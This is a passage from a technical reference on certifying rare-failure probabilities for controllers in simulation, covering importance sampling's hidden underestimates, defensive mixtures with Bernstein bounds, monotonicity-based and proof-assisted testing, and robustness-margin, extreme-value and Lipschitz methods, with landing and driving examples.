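Few of these experiments involved a neural controller, the exceptions being O'Kelly and colleagues' driving system and the learned agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The runway detector is a neural network, but its output did not affect the next image. A rule controls the pendulum, and a standard distance-keeping formula controls the car at the crosswalk. Neither Delecki and colleagues nor Kruse and colleagues describe any of their controllers as neural.

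Methods that move towards failure in stages rely on near-failures to guide them, so they can miss failures that have no near-failures leading to them. Suppose the controller in the normal example fails above 6 and also in a narrow pocket, for x between −3.001 and −3. The pocket has a probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,500 times that of the tail, but a score based on x doesn't indicate where it is. The cross-entropy search moves to 6, has less than a 1% chance of landing in the pocket on the way, and estimates the failure probability at about 10⁻⁹. A plain test of 700,000 runs would have a 95% chance of hitting the pocket.

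## Can an importance-sampling estimate become a certified upper bound?

If the proposal distribution never samples a region where failures occur, the estimate will be too low, and the data will give no sign of it. To certify an upper bound, a tester has to bound how much the unsampled conditions could add to the failure probability. Such bounds exist, but without assumptions about where the failures lie, they require about as many runs as plain testing, or more.

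### An estimate that is 100 times too low

Suppose the landing controller faces a single random disturbance x with a standard normal distribution. It fails when x is above 5.2, which has probability 10⁻⁷, and also when x is below −4.27, which has probability 10⁻⁵. A search finds only the first region, so the tester centres the proposal on 5.2. In 10,000 runs, about half fail. The estimate is close to 10⁻⁷, with a relative error of about 2.4%. The usual 95% interval (two standard errors either side) runs from 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, but the true failure probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about 100 times higher. A plain test of 300,000 runs would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in the second region.

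As in the earlier example with failures in both tails, only runs that almost never occur would correct the estimate. About one run in 10²¹ lands in the larger region, and each such run has a weight of at least 3 × 10¹⁵. The required number of runs depends on M, and these rare runs make its true value about 4.5 × 10²¹. The tester calculates about 7 from the observed weights.

Arief, Bai and colleagues prove a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). Their system fails when x is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on γ. The example has γ = 5.2 and k = 0.82. As γ grows, the true M grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate very probably settles near the probability of the region above γ alone, and the observed M grows only in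 proportion to γ. If k is below 1, the missed region is the more likely of the two. A preliminary version, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), explains that the results make the failure set look smaller than it is.

The normal-approximation interval doesn't reveal the error because its width comes from the same weights as the estimate. The approximation is accurate only once the runs have visited every region that matters, which takes more than 10²¹ runs in the example. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that the sample variance is a poor test of convergence in general. A tester who stops once the variance falls below a chosen tolerance will probably stop within a number of runs that depends only on that tolerance, not on the two distributions. The number needed can be exponentially larger, so a small variance is necessary for an accurate estimate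 but doesn't guarantee one.

The weights of all runs, including those that pass, should average 1, but checking this can't distinguish the proposal in the example from a good one. The average would be far below 1 both in the example and for a good proposal, such as one centred on 6 when the controller fails only above 6.

Arief and colleagues observed the same effect in experiments. On a problem with two random inputs and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, a cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution found only one of the two important regions. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Another problem had five inputs and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸. The system failed whenever the point given by those inputs lay outside a ball, so failures were equally likely in every direction. Mixtures of 25,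 50 and 75 normal distributions all underestimated the failure probability, again with small reported errors.

A proposal with heavier tails is less likely to miss a failure region. In an example with three failure regions in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, a light-tailed proposal missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A heavy-tailed one sampled farther out, which made finding that region more likely but not certain.

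Missing a region does little harm if the region is minor. If the proposal in the example were centred on −4.27, it would miss the region above 5.2, but the estimate would be only 1% too low. Bai, Huang and colleagues argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) that variance is too strict a measure in such cases, because runs that land in the minor region would inflate it but almost never occur. They propose judging an estimator by its probability of coming close to p with a moderate number of runs. They prove that a proposal aimed at the most likely failure meets this standard for light-tailed distributions and increasingly rare failures.

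This result helps when there are many disturbances and finding every failure region would take too much computing. But the tester must know that the region found is the most likely one, and in the example it was not. Bai and colleagues warn of underestimation. They recommend the variance-based measures where finding all the regions is feasible, and say that their condition on the number of runs still needs diagnostics to detect when it fails.

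### Bounding the weights

The missed region did so much damage because its weights had no useful upper limit. Dietrich and colleagues limit the weights with a defensive mixture. They draw a share α of the episodes from a surrogate distribution s(**x**) concentrated on suspected failures, and the remaining 1 − α from the nominal distribution n(**x**). The weight is then

w(**x**) = n(**x**)/(α s(**x**) + (1 − α) n(**x**)) ≤ 1/(1 − α),

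because dropping the first term of the denominator can only increase the fraction. With α = 0.5, no weight exceeds 2.

Each run contributes Z = w(**x**)F(**x**), which lies between 0 and W = 1/(1 − α) and has average p. The exact binomial bound no longer applies, because Z can take values other than 0 and 1. Dietrich and colleagues instead divide Z by W to get a number between 0 and 1, apply Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, and multiply by W again. With probability at least 1 − δ,

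p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average of the N values and V̂ their sample variance. This is the last line of their proof. The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term too, which would make the bound much looser.

The bound holds for any surrogate fixed before the N runs. A poor surrogate makes the bound larger, but the probability that the bound is false is still at most δ. Ray and Thakkar note that bounded weights also allow empirical Bernstein confidence sequences, which remain valid if the tester stops when the estimate seems to have settled.

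To build the surrogate, Dietrich and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results. They run most new tests at uncertain points near the predicted edge of the failure region and the rest at random points. They then draw a polytope, a shape with flat sides, around the predicted failures and use the uniform distribution inside it as the surrogate.

Their first test is a car that must brake behind another. They computed a set of supposedly safe starting states assuming braking at 8 m/s², then tested it with braking at only 3 m/s² to imitate an inaccurate model. With starting states drawn uniformly from the set, the failure probability was about 0.00845, estimated from 10⁸ plain runs. The gap between the weighted bound and this value shrank roughly as 1/N, while the gap for the exact binomial bound shrank roughly as 1/√N.

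The second test is a quadrotor with 12 state variables that must stay below 1.5 metres for five seconds and above 0.92 metres after the first second. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143. The reference value from 10⁸ plain runs was about 0.0137. The theorem as printed would have given a weighted bound of at least 0.020, so the reported 0.0138 must come from the version in the proof. The surrogate missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because the nominal part of the mixture could still sample them.

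Both systems fail about once in 100 runs, so neither experiment tests the method on rare failures. In the braking example, if the surrogate matched the failure region exactly, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the weighted method would need about 25,000 runs to bring its bound within 10% of the true failure probability, and the binomial bound would need about 35,000. To come within 1%, they would need about 370,000 and 3.2 million runs. The method saves the most runs when the tester wants to measure a moderate failure probability precisely.

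### The floor of the weighted bound

The first two terms of the bound are never negative, so the bound is at least as large as its last term. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that term is about 17/N. Certifying ε = 10⁻⁹ therefore takes at least 1.7 × 10¹⁰ runs, nearly six times as many as the zero-failure test needs. At one second per run on one core, that is about 545 years, compared with 95 for the zero-failure test.

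Part of this excess comes from the Bernstein bound, which the tester can replace with a simpler argument if no run fails. If p is above ε, the conditions in which the controller fails have nominal probability above ε, and each run enters that set with probability at least (1 − α)ε. The probability of N runs without a failure is therefore at most (1 − (1 − α)ε)^N. Setting this bound to δ = 0.05 gives N ≈ 3.0/((1 − α)ε). The next table compares this count with the Bernstein count for ε = 10⁻⁹ and the same δ.

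| Share α from the surrogate | Largest weight | Fewest runs, weighted Bernstein | Runs if none fails, simpler argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 | 8.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 10 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 86 billion | 30 billion |

Both counts rise with α, because only the nominal draws are sure to cover the conditions that the surrogate misses.

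### Why no proposal can avoid the 1/ε count

A sharper formula would not solve the problem. The argument for this is original to this reference, and it extends the earlier argument about hidden faults to episodes drawn at random from a proposal distribution.

1. Divide all possible starts and disturbances into K regions, each with nominal probability just above ε, so that K is about 1/ε.
2. The proposal's probabilities for these regions add up to 1, so it visits at least one region, R, with probability at most 1/K per run, or about ε.
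3. Compare a controller that never fails with one that fails everywhere in R and nowhere else. The second controller misses the target.
4. Until a run lands in R, the two controllers give identical results. The chance that N runs all miss R is at least (1 − 1/K)^N.

If the procedure always certifies the perfect controller, it also certifies the bad controller with probability at least (1 − 1/K)^N. Keeping this probability below δ = 0.05 takes at least about 3.0/ε runs with any fixed proposal, the same number as the zero-failure test.

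An adaptive method changes its proposal as results come in, so the tester can't identify R from a single distribution. When the method tests the perfect controller, its N runs make N visits in total to the K regions, so at least one region receives N/K visits or fewer on average. The chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that at least one run visits that region is at most N/K. A controller that fails only there gives the same results as the perfect one until the first visit, so until then the method also chooses the same proposals. As in the earlier argument, N must be at least 0.95K.

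For ε = 10⁻⁹, this means at least about 950 million runs, including any the method uses to train a surrogate or search for failures. As with hand-picked scenarios, the method can reduce the number of runs by a factor of about three at most. Recording whole trajectories instead of pass or fail does not help, because the two controllers can behave identically outside R. A method can do better only by assuming something that rules out such a controller.

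A tester can still use importance sampling to show with few runs that a controller misses its target. A missed region can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on p remains valid. In the first example, suppose the tester counts only failures with x above 5.2, where no weight exceeds 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 runs, Hoeffding's bound gives 95% confidence that p is at least about 8 × 10⁻⁸, 80 times a target of 10⁻⁹. If failures occurred only in this region, a plain test would need 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

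### Assuming that worse conditions are never safer

Arief and colleagues' remedy, Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation), relies on a condition they call orthogonal monotonicity. If the system fails under some disturbances, it must also fail when any of them is larger and none is smaller. For example, if a landing fails with a 20-knot crosswind and a 2-metre error in measured altitude, it must also fail with a 25-knot crosswind and the same error. This rules out isolated pockets of failure.

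Under this assumption, a single passing run can rule out failure across a large set of conditions. Suppose x is a standard normal disturbance that is dangerous only when it is large. If the controller passes at x = 6, it passes at every smaller value, so the failure probability p is at most 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after one run. With 15 independent disturbances, one passing run with all of them at about 6.4 would prove nearly the same bound. But few controllers would pass such a run, so the tester has to combine many passing runs that are extreme in different ways.

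Deep-PrAE's first stage (steps 1 to 3) learns which conditions may be unsafe, and its second (steps 4 and 5) estimates their probability.

1. Run the simulator on a first batch of conditions, drawn by any method that produces a good share of failures.
2. Mark as safe every condition that is no more extreme than a passing run. Each passing run clears a box between itself and the origin.
3. Train a neural network to classify conditions as safe or unsafe, and shift its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside the cleared boxes. An optimization solver checks this.
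4. Find the dominating points of the set that the network calls unsafe, which are the most likely points in its different parts, and build a proposal with one component for each.
5. Estimate the probability of the unsafe set by importance sampling from this proposal. The classifier decides whether each sample counts, so this stage needs no simulator.

The unsafe set contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on p. A poor classifier loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Because the tester knows the set exactly, the proposal can cover all of it, which keeps the weights small. If the set is x > 6 and the proposal is centred on 6, the weights are at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with a limit of 2 for an equal defensive mixture. The floor of the Bernstein bound falls by the same factor.

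The theorem guarantees that the estimate falls more than a chosen fraction below p with probability at most δ, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with ln(1/p). Dividing the estimate by one minus that fraction gives an upper bound on p. However, the theorem doesn't give an exact sample count, so a certificate also needs a finite-sample bound for the second stage.

On the problem with two random inputs, Deep-PrAE used 10,000 runs for the first stage and 20,000 samples for the second. Its upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true probability, even though the first batch came from the cross-entropy search that had missed a region. Arief and colleagues also tried using the cleared boxes without a classifier. The resulting boundary was rough, which produced 64 dominating points instead of 2 in one case and made the upper bound up to 100 times looser than Deep-PrAE's. For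 a random walk of ten steps, Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

In the last experiment, one car follows another whose driver changes the throttle at random every four seconds for a minute, giving 15 random disturbances. A standard distance-keeping formula controls the following car, and a crash counts as a failure. Plain simulation produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Arief and colleagues say Deep-PrAE needs 1,000 simulator runs, about 400 seconds in total, to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ when the car can brake at no more than 2 m/s². They say plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

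Arief and colleagues describe the driving task as close to monotone but don't prove it. Their evidence is a set of plots that vary two of the first five disturbances at a time and hold the others constant. The true crash probability is also unknown, so the experiment can't confirm the bounds.

The monotonicity assumption is riskier for a neural controller than for a distance-keeping formula. A landing network could fail in 12-knot crosswinds that were rare in its training data and still pass in 15-knot ones. The collision-avoidance networks failed near a jump in one of their inputs as well as in extreme conditions. A single failure, together with a pass in more extreme conditions, refutes monotonicity. Confirming it by sampling is much harder, because a violation confined to a region of nominal probability ε takes about 3.0/ε plain runs to find with 95% probability.

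Deep-PrAE also requires the disturbances to have a light-tailed distribution with a known formula. Its bound is tight only if the first batch includes runs close to the boundary between passing and failing. For tasks that are not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest training a mapping to new variables in which the failures are monotone, but they haven't tried it.

### Testing only what a proof leaves open

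A proof that the controller is safe in part of the conditions rules out hidden pockets there without assuming monotonicity. Let w now be the nominal probability of the conditions that the proof leaves open, and p_R the failure probability within them. All failures lie in the open part, so p = w × p_R, and p is at most ε if p_R is at most ε/w. A zero-failure test with runs drawn only from the open part needs

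N ≈ 3.0 × w/ε

runs at δ = 0.05. If w is already below ε, it needs none. For ε = 10⁻⁹, leaving open one condition in a million would reduce the test to 3,000 runs. The argument about hidden regions still applies inside the open part, which can contain about w/ε regions of nominal probability ε.

Ray and Thakkar derive this count analytically, without testing a controller. Their software example is a safety monitor that always reports "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of its use. One solver call proves this behavior, and each run on the remaining 0.57% is then 176 times as informative as an ordinary run. On a program that flags heavy loads, their tool needed about 520 runs to decide whether the rate met a threshold, regardless of the gap between them. When the gap was 5 × 10⁻⁴ or less, plain sampling still hadn't decided after 200,000 runs. The tool determined the exact rate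 for 59 of 126 standard benchmark programs.

For a controller, the tester can draw conditions from the nominal distribution and simulate only those in the open part. With w = 10⁻³, 3 million runs need 3 billion draws, but a draw takes far less compute than a simulated landing. The tester can also use such draws to estimate w. A million of them give an upper bound about 5% above its true value, which uses up part of the allowed error δ.

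Proofs about neural controllers leave far more than one condition in 1,000 unproved. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) computed which states the aircraft could reach with the collision-avoidance networks in closed loop, and proved 90.3% of the possible initial states safe after about 12 days of computation. If encounters started uniformly across those initial states, w would equal the unproved share, 0.097, and certifying a 10⁻⁹ target would take 290 million runs instead of 3 billion. At one second per run, this saves about 86 years on one core. Real encounters are not uniform, so the saving could be larger or smaller.

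The 2020 paper also suggests a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in an unproved state. The neural controller would then act only where the proof covers it, but the tester would still need the same 3.0 × w/ε runs to test the other controller on the remaining encounters. Retraining the network requires repeating the proof.

*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows in theory that verification can tighten statistical bounds on a network's error rate. The improvement depends on the nominal probability of the verified region and the error observed in a random sample. The paper leaves practical use of this result to future work.

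If the proofs cover enough of the conditions, the tester doesn't need a statistical test. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. The method uses samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs to divide the inputs into regions, then looks for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It refines the regions in order of their probability. The range has no confidence error δ, since the samples only guide the division. The benchmarks include the collision-avoidance networks and a rocket-landing controller, but the guarantee covers a single output for a random input, not a whole landing with hundreds of outputs.

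## Can robustness margins reduce the number of runs?

A robustness margin measures how close a run came to failing. A pass-or-fail count discards this information, so a landing barely inside the marked zone counts the same as one in the middle. Using margins can reduce the number of runs, but only if the tester knows or assumes something about how the controller behaves between an ordinary landing and a crash.

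### A formula for a safe landing

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It joins simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and with words about time such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose that in its last four seconds the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and that it must not sink faster than 2 metres per second once its wheels are less than 1 metre above the runway. Write y for the distance from the centreline, h for the height of the wheels and v for the sink rate. The requirement is then

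always[0,4] (10 − |y| ≥ 0) and always[0,4] (h − 1 ≥ 0 or 2 − v ≥ 0).

The robustness margin replaces the answer "true" or "false" with a number. *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual rules for computing a long formula's margin from the margins of its parts.

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | The value of f at that moment |
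| not A | Minus the margin of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| always A | The smallest margin of A during the interval |
| eventually A | The largest margin of A during the interval |

A short landing shows how the rules work. The last two columns give the margins of the two conditions at each second.

| Time (s) | y (m) | h (m) | v (m/s) | 10 − \|y\| | Larger of h − 1 and 2 − v |
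|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 6 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7 | 1.6 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in each of these columns, which gives 4 and 0.8, and "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the landing's margin is 0.8. It comes from the third second, when the wheels were below 1 metre and the aircraft was sinking 0.8 metres per second slower than the limit.

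The size of a margin depends on how the tester writes the formula. The 4 is in metres and the 0.8 in metres per second, so comparing them is arbitrary. If the tester divided the first condition by 10, to express the offset as a share of its limit, that condition's margin would fall from 4 to 0.4 and the offset would determine the result. Rescaling never changes the margin's sign, so the same landings fail, but it affects any method that uses the margin's size. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also notes that there are many competing definitions of the margin.

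### The smallest margin among N runs

Without further assumptions, the tester can use the smallest margin observed in N independent runs as a bound. If (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, then with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that a new run has a smaller margin is at most ε. This is the same condition on N as for certifying a failure rate of at most ε from zero failures, or for fitting a single threshold with scenario theory.

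Suppose the landing controller completes 3 million runs and its smallest margin is 0.3. At δ = 0.05, the zero-failure test certifies that at most one landing in a million fails. The margins from the same runs support a stronger claim, that at most one landing in a million has a margin below 0.3. The tester learns how much slack the controller has, but still needs 3 million runs to say anything about events with a probability of one in a million.

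Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) tried this in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, using simulated wheeled robots with conventional, not neural, controllers. The robots had to reach their goals without coming within 15 centimetres of one another. Starting positions and goals were random, and each run lasted 30 seconds. With ε = 0.0275 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the rule requires 496 runs, and they used 500. The paper's printed formula for the margin swaps a minimum and a maximum, but the description makes the intended version clear.

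For three robots, the smallest of the 500 margins was 0.0103. Of 20,000 further runs, 0.13% had a smaller margin, far below the guaranteed limit of 2.75%. Such a gap is expected, because a new run falls below the smallest of 500 earlier ones only about 0.2% of the time on average, while the limit has to allow for a very unlucky batch. In 50 repeats of the whole procedure, the share never exceeded 1.14%. Six robots also needed 500 runs, since the required number doesn't depend on how many variables describe the system.

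In one of the 50 batches for three robots, the smallest margin was −2.26. Only the distance to a goal can make the margin so negative, so at least one robot stayed more than two metres from its goal. The statement about future margins was still valid, but it did not show that the robots would complete their task. The margin also cannot exceed 0.1, however far apart the robots stay, because a robot reaches its goal by coming within 0.1 metres of it.

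Some researchers summarise the low margins in a single figure, such as the average of the worst 5%. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) estimates such figures from simulated trajectories with a stated confidence. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) does the same for neural controllers in closed loop and uses the estimates to pick the least risky of several. A few hundred runs can be enough for such a comparison because it concerns fairly common bad runs, but the worst millionth of margins cannot be inferred with certainty from the worst 5%.

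### Why the mean and the standard deviation are not enough

Engineers often describe a design as so many standard deviations away from failure. If the average margin is k standard deviations above zero, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits the failure probability to

p ≤ 1/(1 + k²),

whatever the distribution of the margins. The next table compares this limit with the failure probability for normally distributed margins.

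| Average margin, in standard deviations above zero | Cantelli's limit on p | p if margins are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 4.75 | 4.2% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6.0 | 2.7% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.99% | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | practically zero |

Cantelli's limit is far above the figure for a normal distribution because some distributions reach it. Suppose 100 landings in 101 have a margin of 1.01 and the remaining one has a margin of 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the average is 10 standard deviations above zero, yet about 1% of landings have no margin left. Requiring the distribution to have a single peak lowers the limit only by a factor of 9/4, and a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶ still requires the average to be 667 standard deviations above zero.

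The tester also has to estimate the mean and the standard deviation, and rare failures barely affect either. If a controller's margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, except that 1 landing in 100,000 ends with a margin of −1, those failures raise the standard deviation by 0.2%. A normal distribution with the resulting mean and standard deviation gives a failure probability of about 10⁻²³, while the true one is 10⁻⁵.

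Higher moments would reveal the pocket only if the sample included a landing from the pocket. The average twelfth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is 10,395 for a normal distribution, and the pocket raises it to about 4 × 10¹⁰. Nearly all of that increase comes from the one landing in 100,000 that is from the pocket.

If the margins were normally distributed, about 70 runs with an average margin 7 standard deviations above zero would certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at δ = 0.05, while the zero-failure test would need 3 billion runs. The entire reduction comes from assuming the shape of the distribution's tail, where none of the 70 runs lies.

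### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme value theory makes a weaker assumption, since it models only the most extreme values rather than the whole distribution. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, gives the example of engineers who need a coastal barrier to hold for a hundred years but have only ten years of sea-level records. They fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it.

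For margins, the extreme values are the low ones. The tester

1. picks a threshold u, for example the margin that only 1% of runs fall below;
2. records how far each of those runs falls below u;
3. fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these shortfalls;
4. reads off the probability of a shortfall larger than u, which means a margin below zero.

The generalised Pareto distribution has a scale s and a shape ξ. If a share ζ of runs fall below the threshold, the estimated failure probability is

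p = ζ × (1 + ξu/s)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes ζ × e^(−u/s) when ξ = 0. The choice of distribution rests on a limit theorem, much as the normal distribution does for averages. For a wide class of distributions, the shortfalls come closer to the generalised Pareto form as the threshold moves further into the tail. The theorem doesn't say how far is far enough.

The estimate is very sensitive to the shape. The table gives p when 1% of runs fall below a threshold 16.1 scale units from failure.

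| Shape ξ | Estimated p |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the shape parameter ξ is negative, the tail has an end point. At ξ = −0.1, this end point is 10 scale units below the threshold, so the fitted model assigns failure a probability of zero.

The shape ξ has to be estimated very precisely. Near ξ = 0, its standard error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of runs below the threshold. With 100,000 landings, the tester gets about 1,000 such runs and a standard error of about 0.03, so shapes of 0 and 0.05 are both plausible, although the second gives a failure probability 70 times higher. By the usual large-sample formula, about 2.7 million landings would bring the 95% upper limit to roughly three times the estimate. A zero-failure test for 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion runs, about a thousand times as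 many, but the limit from the fitted curve is valid only if the curve describes the tail all the way to failure.

A hidden pocket of failures breaks this condition without affecting the fit. If a controller crashes in one landing in a million and flies normally in the rest, a test of 100,000 landings has a 90% chance of missing the pocket. When it does, the low margins in the test come from ordinary rough weather. The limit theorem may still apply, but only beyond a threshold so extreme that most runs past it come from the pocket, and the test contains no runs from the pocket.

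### Uses on road vehicles

Most of the published work concerns cars. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson estimated how often rear-end collisions occur, using field-test data from 250,000 kilometres of human driving. With no collisions in that distance, the rule of three would show only that they occur less than once in about 83,000 kilometres. They judged the extreme value estimate reasonable compared with one from crash statistics.

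In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson conclude that the way closeness to a collision is measured has a significant effect on the result. One measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody reacts. Another is the braking needed to avoid the collision, as a share of what the car can achieve. Suppose one car closes in at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres ahead, and another closes in at 30 metres per second on one 75 metres ahead. Both are 2.5 seconds from impact, but the first needs to brake at 2 m/s² and the second at 6 m/s², which is close to the limit on a wet road. The braking measure, which is based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, gave more credible estimates.

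Fitting the model also involves judgment. Åsljung describes two ways of fitting it to the same data. When the fit relied on a few of the most extreme events, the drivers came out as significantly better than average. He attributes this to their being trained test drivers, which may be right but can't be checked against crash statistics for ordinary drivers. The threshold should include as many events as possible while the model still fits. In practice, people choose it by inspecting how the estimated shape changes with the threshold and relying on experience.

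Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, replace this judgement with optimisation over several criteria. They apply it to the braking measure in field data from Volvo cars and report an estimated mean time between failures with confidence intervals. Such intervals normally cover uncertainty in the fitted scale and shape parameters, but not the possibility that the tail has a different form from the one fitted.

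Studies with data from self-driving cars often estimate the short-term risk of a crash in the traffic at a given place, rather than how often the car's own controller fails. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) takes the lowest time to collision for each pair of vehicles on a conflicting course in Waymo's sensor data, and fits a tail that depends on variables such as steering angle. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes similar models for six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

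Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, review ways to shorten road testing and count extreme value analysis among the most promising. In studies by Åsljung and colleagues, it needed much less driving than a conventional hypothesis test. Betschinske and colleagues also find that its accuracy depends heavily on how closeness to a collision is measured, and that nobody has published criteria for choosing a measure. For automatic emergency braking, Schrimpf has also suggested estimating the rate of false alarms by measuring how close the system came to braking without cause and extrapolating from that. An outside tester couldn't compute this measure because it uses the system's internal signals.

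Near-misses may be a less reliable guide to collisions for a neural controller than for human drivers. A human who follows too closely has many near-misses for each collision, so near-misses help predict collisions. Åsljung mentions a camera system that fails to classify a type of object missing from its training data. A car with that fault may drive perfectly until it meets such an object. If the measure of closeness comes from the same sensors, the car can hit the object without the measure ever showing a threat. In simulation, the tester can at least compute the margin from the true positions.

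### Clearing a neighbourhood with each run

The methods so far extrapolate from the distribution of the margins. Another approach uses a bound on how fast the margin can change as the disturbances change. Suppose the tester can prove that a one-unit change in the disturbances changes the margin by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant. A run with margin m then shows that the controller also passes under all disturbances less than m/L away, which rules out narrow pockets of failure within that distance.

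If the cleared neighbourhoods cover all the conditions that matter, the result is a proof and has no confidence error. The number of runs needed depends on the number of random inputs, d. Suppose each input is a standard normal variable. Values beyond ±7 can be ignored because their total probability is below 10⁻⁹ even with 200 inputs. If each run clears all conditions in which every input is within 1 of its value in that run, it covers a width of 2 in each input. Covering the range from −7 to 7 then takes 7 runs for one input, 7 × 7 for two and 7^d for d.

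| Random inputs | Runs if m/L = 1 | Runs if m/L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 49 | 196 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 537,824 |
| 10 | 280 million | 290 billion |
| 200 | 10¹⁶⁹ | 10²²⁹ |

With m/L = 1 and 12 or more inputs, the grid needs more runs than a zero-failure test for 10⁻⁹. Leaving out the corners of the grid, where a dozen inputs are extreme at once, would help somewhat. It isn't enough for a landing with 200 random gusts, because even the best-placed run covers only about 10⁻³³ of the total probability. The margins also shrink towards zero near the boundary between passing and failing, so the runs there have to be ever closer together. The tester can stop before reaching the boundary and apply a zero-failure test to the uncovered part, as with the part that a proof leaves open.

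Random runs can make better use of L if the disturbances are normal. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a set of conditions has probability Φ(−z), where Φ is the normal distribution function, then the set of all points within distance r of it has probability at least Φ(r − z). Every condition within m/L of a failure has a margin of at most m, so if margins that low are rare, failures must be much rarer. Distance here is Euclidean distance over all inputs, and the number of inputs doesn't appear in the bound. The table shows how large m/L must be to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at δ = 0.05, where m is the smallest margin observed.

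| Runs | Chance of a margin below m, at most | m/L needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 4.4 |
| 2,995 | 10⁻³ | 2.9 |
| 3.0 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 |
| 3.0 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

A tester who has a valid L can therefore use the smallest margin to reduce the number of runs. At one second per landing, testing a controller with m/L = 1.2 would take 35 days on one core instead of 95 years.

### Why L is hard to bound for a neural loop

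Combining margins by taking the smaller or larger of two numbers never makes them more sensitive. Sensitivity is harder to bound in the closed loop, because a gust in the first second changes the next measurement, which changes the command, which changes the next position, and so on for hundreds of steps. If the tester can prove only that a difference grows by at most 10% per step, the bound after 200 steps is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A good controller damps most disturbances, so the true sensitivity may be close to 1. Proving this requires analyzing the network and the vehicle together over every state they can reach, which is difficult for the same reason as computing reachable sets.

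Some systems have no finite L. The collision-avoidance networks switch between separate advisories, so an arbitrarily small change in an angle can reverse the turn, as happened shortly before one of Bak and Tran's collisions. The aircraft then ends up in a very different place.

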